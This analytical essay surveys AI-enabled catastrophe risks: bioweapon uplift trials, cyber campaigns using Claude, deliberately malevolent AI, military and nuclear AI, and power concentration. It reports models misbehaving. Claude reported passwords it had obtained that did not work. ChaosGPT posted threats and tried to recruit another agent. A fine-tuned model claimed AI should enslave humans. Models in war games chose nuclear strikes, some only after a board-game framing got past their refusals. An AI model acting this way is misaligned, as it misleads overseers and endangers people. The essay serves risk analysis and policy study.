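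Of the terms in the formula, only the number of users is roughly known. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people want mass death and would act on it, or of how likely they are to succeed with or without AI. The formula also leaves out how long they have to try, how many people a successful attack would kill, and whether the police would catch them first.

The average can also mislead. If 99 of the 100 people have no chance and the last, a trained virologist, has a 1% chance, the expected number of attacks is still 0.01. But AI's effect on the risk now depends almost entirely on how much it helps the virologist, which a trial of uplift in beginners would not measure.

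A hundredfold rise in the chance of success can come from smaller improvements at several steps. Somebody who has a 16% chance of passing each of five independent steps succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. If AI multiplied the chance at each step by 2.5, to 40%, the same person would succeed about once in 100.

Forecasters expect greater skill to raise the risk of catastrophe by less than the formula implies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. One plausible reason is that such an outbreak could start in many ways that do not depend on beginners using chatbots.

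### Biology on a screen

By early 2025, AI models could answer practical virology questions better than most virologists. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But such answers are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of hard biology problems to solve at a computer. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

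The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using all the help available. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards.

Six of the trial's eight sets relied on ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The effect is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the trial tested only tasks done on a computer.

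### Biology in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus. The developers' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

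Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could be due to chance. People with models were more likely to succeed at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this result just missed statistical significance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

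So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later calculation that pooled all the tasks gave an uplift of 1.42-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

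The top of that range is close to the 2.5 in the five-step example. If the central estimate applied to each of the five steps, success would still be nearly six times as likely. But Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, so the gains on individual tasks did not simply multiply.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several smaller trials that preceded these two. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

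| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed weapons topics | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | A trend in favour of AI, but too few people to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference in completion |

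A new analysis of the largest trial casts some doubt on whether the need for hands-on skill protects the public as much as the table suggests. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. It found that only 29 people with models had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had chosen the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made manual skill look like the obstacle.

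Many participants had therefore failed at a stage that needed no manual skill, often because a model had given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% is an upper bound, since those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the laboratory work. Still, it would be rash to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about the models of December 2026.

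Researchers disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) use their team's about 60 years of laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. AI and laboratory robots may also replace some of the skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, leading models matched or exceeded human experts, and a small OpenAI model successfully ran a routine procedure on a laboratory robot.

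Materials remain a serious obstacle. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory with everything the tasks required and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without alarming a supplier, then produce and spread a dangerous agent without being killed by it. No trial has measured how much AI helps with all of these steps, and for good reason nobody is likely to run one.

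### What the labs say about their own models

Frontier labs set thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, a rating for models that might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the decision as a precaution.

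Anthropic considers a model to have reached its CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with "some uncertainty".

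The November card for Mythos 5.2, whose results Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, keeps that verdict. Anthropic asked teams of specialists to work with the model on difficult scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce unaided, up from 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

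Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but calls such assessments "a function of vibes", because Anthropic does not specify what score would change its conclusion. The complaint is fair, since the company that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold also wants to sell it.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. This also shut out honest biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% in August but continued to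 bar virology and toxicology.

Safeguards of this kind work only while the company controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open model, such as one of Reflection's, can train it to stop refusing requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model helped novices plan a biological attack more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The trial covered only written plans, and its results were not statistically significant.

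Comparing a new model with what attackers can already get is sensible because it measures the harm that a release would add. This is a quantitative version of the replaceability argument. But if each developer measures only the small increase in danger since the last release, these increases could add up to a large one without any developer having withheld a model.

### People who have already tried

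On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude that included five worrying biology cases. In each, scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). The headline of Elgan (2026), *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, goes far beyond the cases Gounder describes. Research that could support a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic had only the chats to judge by.

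Elgan describes another, more alarming case. Users in Yemen, whom Elgan takes to be the Houthi movement, were reportedly using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work on a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. An armed movement of that size is not an individual or a small group, and designing a missile is much easier than building one that flies. But neither the biology cases nor the missile work involved beginners, the people nearly all the large trials have tested.

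Evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article whose title means roughly "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", describes an experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery system in reverse. It generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That is little evidence of how much AI would help terrorists, because they already know of many poisons. Aum struggled to make and spread a well-known one. The article adds that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient.

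### Cyber attacks

Criminals and governments have used AI more openly in cyber attacks than in any other kind of attack. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

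Neither campaign came close to causing mass harm, and neither was meant to. The criminal wanted money, and the Chinese group was apparently spying. Anthropic supplied most of the public information about both, so campaigns that relied on downloaded models are probably underrepresented in public reports.

Killing many people by cyberattack is difficult even for a hostile state. When Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours. A ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024 delayed thousands of appointments and operations, and a hospital trust later found that the attack had contributed to one patient's death. To kill thousands, an attacker would probably have to keep power, water or hospitals shut down across a large area for weeks while people worked to repair them.

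AI has improved a lot since those campaigns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one level above the "High" rating of earlier models. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release. The older campaigns are therefore a poor guide to what a group could do with unrestricted access to Astra.

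The best objection is that defenders can use the same abilities. A software company can search its own code before attackers do, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Anthropic gives approved security organisations access to Mythos for this reason. But hospitals and water companies often run old software and may take months to install a repair that an attacker can study the day it is released. Defenders are worse off in biology, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

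### Building an AI to do harm

The cases so far involve people misusing models that others built for ordinary purposes. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) asked who might build a malevolent AI on purpose. They followed the computer security practice of publishing weaknesses so that others can fix them, but left out any details that would help an attacker.

Their list of possible builders has eleven entries. Armed forces, governments, corporations, criminals, hackers and would-be world rulers might want power, money or information. Doomsday cults might want the end of the world, psychopaths might want fame, and depressed people might want to die by AI. The last two entries are people who deny that AI is risky and so ignore precautions, and unethical safety researchers who create a dangerous system to justify their funding.

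Most of these builders would want to survive, so they have a reason not to release anything that might kill everyone. That supports the objection that few people want mass death. The entry on depressed people is also unfair to a very large group, almost none of whom are a danger to others. But the expected-attacks formula does not require many people who want mass death, and Aum shows that some exist.

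Pistono and Yampolskiy focused on two warning signs, which are secret, closed code and the lack of an expert oversight board that can review a project and stop it. They expected malevolent builders to obstruct such a board by spreading doubt about the dangers or by persuading a small country to stay out of an international treaty. They also listed reckless choices, such as connecting an untested system to the internet or putting it in charge of power plants or nuclear weapons.

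The two main signs are a poor way to identify malicious developers because they fit almost every frontier lab. No outside board can veto a new model at OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies keep their best models closed. Pistono and Yampolskiy admitted that open code is risky too, since it lets less skilled people turn a safe system into a malevolent one. In 2016 they welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a promising step.

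In The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy argued that deliberate malice is a greater danger than the others because a system built to do harm may also have every other kind of safety problem, and its consequences would probably be the worst. But bugs and poor control would often make a malevolent system fail, just as they make useful systems fail. A cult that wanted an AI to pursue human extinction reliably would have to solve much the same control problem as a lab that wants an AI to be helpful, with less money and fewer engineers.

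ChaosGPT was the first well-known attempt to do this. In April 2023, an anonymous user ran Auto-GPT, a program released days earlier that let OpenAI's models work through a list of goals by themselves, and told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. It harmed nobody, but it searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found information about the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb, and posted threats on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused.

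The user may only have wanted an audience, but the episode weakens the assumption that nobody would give an AI such a goal. ChaosGPT was harmless because it was not capable enough. Later malicious systems had narrower aims. WormGPT, which criminals could rent from mid-2023, ran on an older open model and mainly wrote fraudulent emails.

Making a model malevolent has since proved easier than Pistono and Yampolskiy might have expected. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a leading OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Although the examples contained no opinions about people, the model began answering some unrelated questions with claims that AI should enslave humans. A model that makes such claims is still far from being able to act on them. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could act, but nobody had told them to cause harm, so their behaviour is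 only a rough guide to what a person with ChaosGPT's goals and hundreds of modern agents could do.

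## How could strong AI in armed forces lead to a catastrophe?

Armed forces already own the weapons that a terrorist would need AI to make, but AI could let them kill on a larger scale, make wars easier to start, or push a crisis beyond anyone's control. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke argued that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon, because production limits and costs made them a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw much more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

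It helps to distinguish between such cases. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that "military AI" covers many kinds of system, and that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For example, a drone that finds its own target after losing its radio link has little in common with a program that summarises intelligence for a general.

### Killing that scales with machines

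An army that wants to launch more piloted drones must train more pilots. If the drones select their own targets, the size of an attack depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can manufacture. If a state launched a million small drones and each had a one in ten chance of killing somebody, they would kill about 100,000 people, roughly as many as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The attacker would also have to carry the drones within range, since most small drones cannot fly far.

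The production limits that Maas and colleagues relied on have loosened since 2022. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, though people piloted most of them. The United States has been slower. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous machines within two years but reportedly delivered hundreds. The $54.6 billion that the Pentagon has requested for autonomous warfare in 2027 could speed up production. Even so, a government that had nuclear weapons could commit mass murder more cheaply with them than with drones.

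Mass killing by drone swarm requires malign intent, because somebody has to order it. Autonomous weapons could also cause more deaths without such an order, by making ordinary wars easier to start. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this risk exists even if the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. The argument makes no assumptions about superhuman AI.

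One argument is that strong AI could make governments more willing to fight by replacing soldiers with machines. A government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home. This makes it easier to justify invading a much weaker country to voters. Governments of equally strong countries may risk small clashes that they would once have avoided, and these clashes can grow. Weaker countries that cannot kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Better weapons increase these risks because they replace more soldiers.

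The crux is a simple product:

Total deaths = number of wars × average deaths per war

If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not estimate either change. Their evidence for expecting more wars comes mostly from earlier military technologies, which may be a poor guide.

There are good replies to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. A government has a duty to protect its soldiers, and it would be strange to keep them in danger so that voters stay reluctant to fight. Cheap drones also help defenders, and a small country that could destroy an invasion fleet with them might deter the invasion. Ukraine has used drones to hold off a larger army. But both sides in that war have suffered enormous casualties despite using drones on an unprecedented scale, so armies are still far from fighting without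 people. Their argument fits a strong country attacking a weak one better than a war between equals.

It is often unclear how autonomous today's weapons are. The Israeli Harpy, an older design, can find and destroy radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, uses an Nvidia computing module to track targets by itself. Some drones in Ukraine can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link to their pilot, but they are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here if the pilot has already picked the target. The Turkish Kargu-2, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the most advanced systems for attacking people, has been deployed in Libya. A United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that it had hunted retreating fighters there, but did not establish that it had killed anyone without an operator's command.

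### Decisions too fast for people to check

Two rival militaries may each have good reason to automate their weapons, even though doing so can endanger both. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its navy lets a computer fire the ship's defences. The rival navy then needs faster missiles and faster defences. As both sides speed up, the people in charge have less time to check whether an alarm is real. If one side's system fires by mistake, the other's may fire back before any officer understands what happened.

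Rivalry and haste could be enough for strong AI in armed forces to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody intends harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the British jet for a missile. The losses ended there because the victims were allies who did not shoot back. A similar mistake between two hostile fleets could start a battle.

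Cyber weapons may be even harder to supervise, because they can act at a distance and through many computers at once. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated this danger.

In targeting, a person approves each attack, but software proposes possible targets faster than anyone can examine them. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation over their own judgement (automation bias). Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the "human in the loop" can become someone who presses a button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

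The best-known example comes from Gaza. Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which helps produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published allegations by six intelligence officers about a second system, Lavender. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The armed forces denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

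If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so these remain allegations. Commanders decided how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept, so even if the allegations are true, they would not show that the software alone caused the deaths.

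Less is publicly known about the use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude to help identify targets, but it is unclear from the report how much the officers relied on the model. Nobody has publicly established whether AI played any part in the American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

Military AI could make each strike more accurate and still kill more people by mistake, if it leads to enough additional strikes. Supporters argue that tired, frightened people make terrible mistakes too, and that better information could spare civilians. This is plausible for a single strike, and claims about precision usually concern the error rate. But a commander can use the time that AI saves to check each target more carefully, or to attack more targets. If AI halves the error rate while the number of strikes quadruples, twice as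 many strikes go wrong.

Errors of this kind can kill hundreds or thousands of people. To cause a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions, they would almost certainly have to involve nuclear weapons.

### AI in nuclear command

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket launches. A machine that passed the warning on as certain could have left Soviet leaders with minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

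AI could cause a nuclear war even if it had no authority to launch weapons. It could misread sensor data, as the Soviet system did. It could tell a president, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that the enemy is about to strike. It could also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early, even if its rival only wanted better surveillance. Any of these could lead to catastrophe when rivals act in haste, even if nobody wants one.

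A nuclear war could kill far more people than drones could. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Scientists dispute how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and the estimate depends on this, but even a much smaller death toll would be a catastrophe.

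*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover the final decision but do not stop an AI model from shaping the warnings and options that reach the person who makes it.

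The best argument for automating retaliation is deterrence. If an enemy might kill a country's leaders in a first strike, a system that retaliates without them removes the reason to try. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", for this purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. But having less control also makes it harder to stop a response to a false alarm. It would be safer to use AI to check warnings for errors and leave the response to people, provided that officers did not come to trust the AI blindly.

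### Language models in war games

Researchers cannot stage a real nuclear crisis, so they test language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) reports an influential early experiment. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting scenario ten times.

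All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. When the simulation began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, on a scale that gave 60 points to a nuclear action. In those runs, about 0.2% of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were nuclear, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for an attack.

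Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users could control this tendency with little effort. They repeated the peaceful opening with a small open model. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. However, they tested only one model, and an officer could also use prompts to make a model more aggressive.

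Three experiments from 2026 used much newer models. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models short scenarios written by specialists, each with a fixed list of options, and collected about 380,000 answers across four areas of nuclear policy.

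| Experiment | Decision | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Every move in 21 two-player crises | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games; all-out nuclear war reached three times |
| Touchent | Whether to strike a defenceless opponent when already winning, with prompts in English | Models launched in between 0% and 100% of runs, depending on the model |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in each of 76 crisis scenarios | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers; use in under 2% |

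A risk of nuclear use that seems small in one piece of advice can become large over a long crisis, so the gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks. Payne counted whole games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played for victory, and some scenarios warned them that an opportunity might not come again. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win. The decision was presented as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Claude Opus 4.6 still never launched a strike in English when it was already winning, while GPT-5.2 always did. These percentages are not estimates of how likely a real war is.

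In two experiments, AI models escalated more often when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in Payne's open-ended games and every time in those with a deadline, although the games with a deadline also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler test with four models and 320 games. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games, in 42.5% of those where the models could communicate, and in all of those where the models knew the game would end after ten rounds.

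Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, though one of those steps was already a large nuclear attack. No model made even a minor concession in any game. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. These results give reason to doubt that AI advisers would make deterrence more stable.

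The models' advice was also erratic. Jensen and colleagues ran each crisis prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of the difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones.

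A text game is very different from real command, in which a president has advisers, a telephone line to the enemy and a family who might die. According to Rivera and colleagues, people in comparable war games tend to be more cautious than the models, but Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so nobody knows how consistent human experts would have been. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the strongest lesson is about using them for advice. An officer who asks a model once gets a single confident answer and cannot see that the next run would have recommended something else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that there is not yet a way to verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

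### The rules on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It permits them, though it is often mistaken for a ban. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Some defensive systems that must react to sudden attacks are exempt from the review.

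"Appropriate" can mean very little human involvement, as long as somebody made a considered decision to use the weapon. The directive is also a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress, which could affect the contract limits that depend on it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

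International rules are further behind. Most governments want them, and 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The committee's chair, a Peruvian diplomat, proposed a draft by 2028.

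After an all-night session, the conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a weaker decision. The parties will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Guardian blames Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also name the United States. The decision is still a step forward, since governments had discussed the subject for 13 years without agreeing to draft anything. But the countries building the most advanced weapons can still veto the text.

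The United States is reorganising its forces around these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones.

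A new command would give autonomous weapons a permanent advocate in the competition for funding. It would not by itself remove people from decisions to kill, and a single headquarters might make common safety standards easier to enforce. Congress has to authorise the command by law, but the two officials in charge of the project wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

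## How could strong AI help a few people seize or keep power?

A government with an army of machines would need fewer people to agree before it could use force on its own citizens. A ruler now depends on soldiers and police to carry out threats, officials to run the ministries, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. All of them can refuse, so a sensible ruler keeps enough of them content. If strong AI, with robots for the physical work, could do these jobs, the ruler would need far fewer people's cooperation and would have less reason to treat people well.

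*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this check works in the security forces. A government cannot do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both limits, even if nobody intends it to. A government that buys patrol robots to save money still becomes less dependent on its police.

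Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies similar reasoning to workers. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and happy, since they then work better and pay more tax. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have more reason to please those companies. Big undertakings also need many people who at least don't object to them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

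### The troops who would not storm the White House

On 18 August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow and announced that they had taken power. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded almost every armed unit in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with a large crowd around it. Some army units went over to him. The plotters wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to lead an assault on the building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on 21 August.

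If the assault troops had been machines, the outcome would have depended on whose orders they followed. Machines loyal to the head of the KGB would have attacked, while ones trained to uphold the constitution might have refused more reliably than Alpha did, since nobody could have threatened or bribed them. Automation therefore gives great power to whoever decides in advance what the machines will obey. It also makes the result more extreme, because a thousand copies of one model will probably all do much the same thing, whereas some human soldiers obey an unlawful order while others hesitate.

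Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard too, because it protects people only when enough soldiers refuse at once. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

A plot also needs people who can keep a secret. If each plotter independently has a 99% chance of staying silent, a group of ten keeps its secret about 90% of the time, while a group of 1,000 does so about once in 23,000 attempts. AI could let ten people do the work of 1,000. Still, Hadshar points out that a few battalions without any technological advantage have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Such coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so AI would make the biggest difference there.

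### Hibbard's early version

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made this argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), which he put online in 2014, well before large language models existed. Most of the book concerns the mathematics of designing safe AI, but he expected researchers to solve the technical problems and thought the greatest risks were political. He wrote that "the more likely threat" was a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else, rather than AI fighting humanity as in films. Military AI, he argued, could let such a group rule by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". He considered this a greater long-term danger than robot weapons that hit the wrong people.

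His mathematics shows how little would separate a public servant from a tyrant's tool. Suppose that an AI system chooses actions to maximise a weighted sum of how much each person values the result:

U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Here u₁ is how highly the first person rates an outcome, c₁ is the weight the system gives that person, and the weights add up to 1. If all the weights are equal, the system serves everybody. A company might set the weights in proportion to the shares each person owns. At the extreme, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. The system can work perfectly in all three cases, so solving misalignment would not prevent the third. Hibbard adds that a system serving one owner would serve that owner better if it knew more about other people. It would therefore tend to spy on them unless the owner valued their privacy.

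To give everyone's values equal weight, Hibbard's own proposed system would need enough information about every person to predict what they want. He calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits that it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. Anyone who changed the weights would also gain a surveillance system that covers everyone. Having several competing systems would avoid a single point of control, but Hibbard thinks the competition might harm people in ways that nobody could predict. He calls the choice "a real dilemma" and does not resolve it.

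Hibbard proposed that the law treat the designers and managers of advanced AI as representatives of all humanity, with a duty to work in public. That would help as long as courts and voters could still act on what they learned. He supported his claim about which threat was more likely with history and with psychological research on how power reduces empathy, but he did not estimate how probable either threat was.

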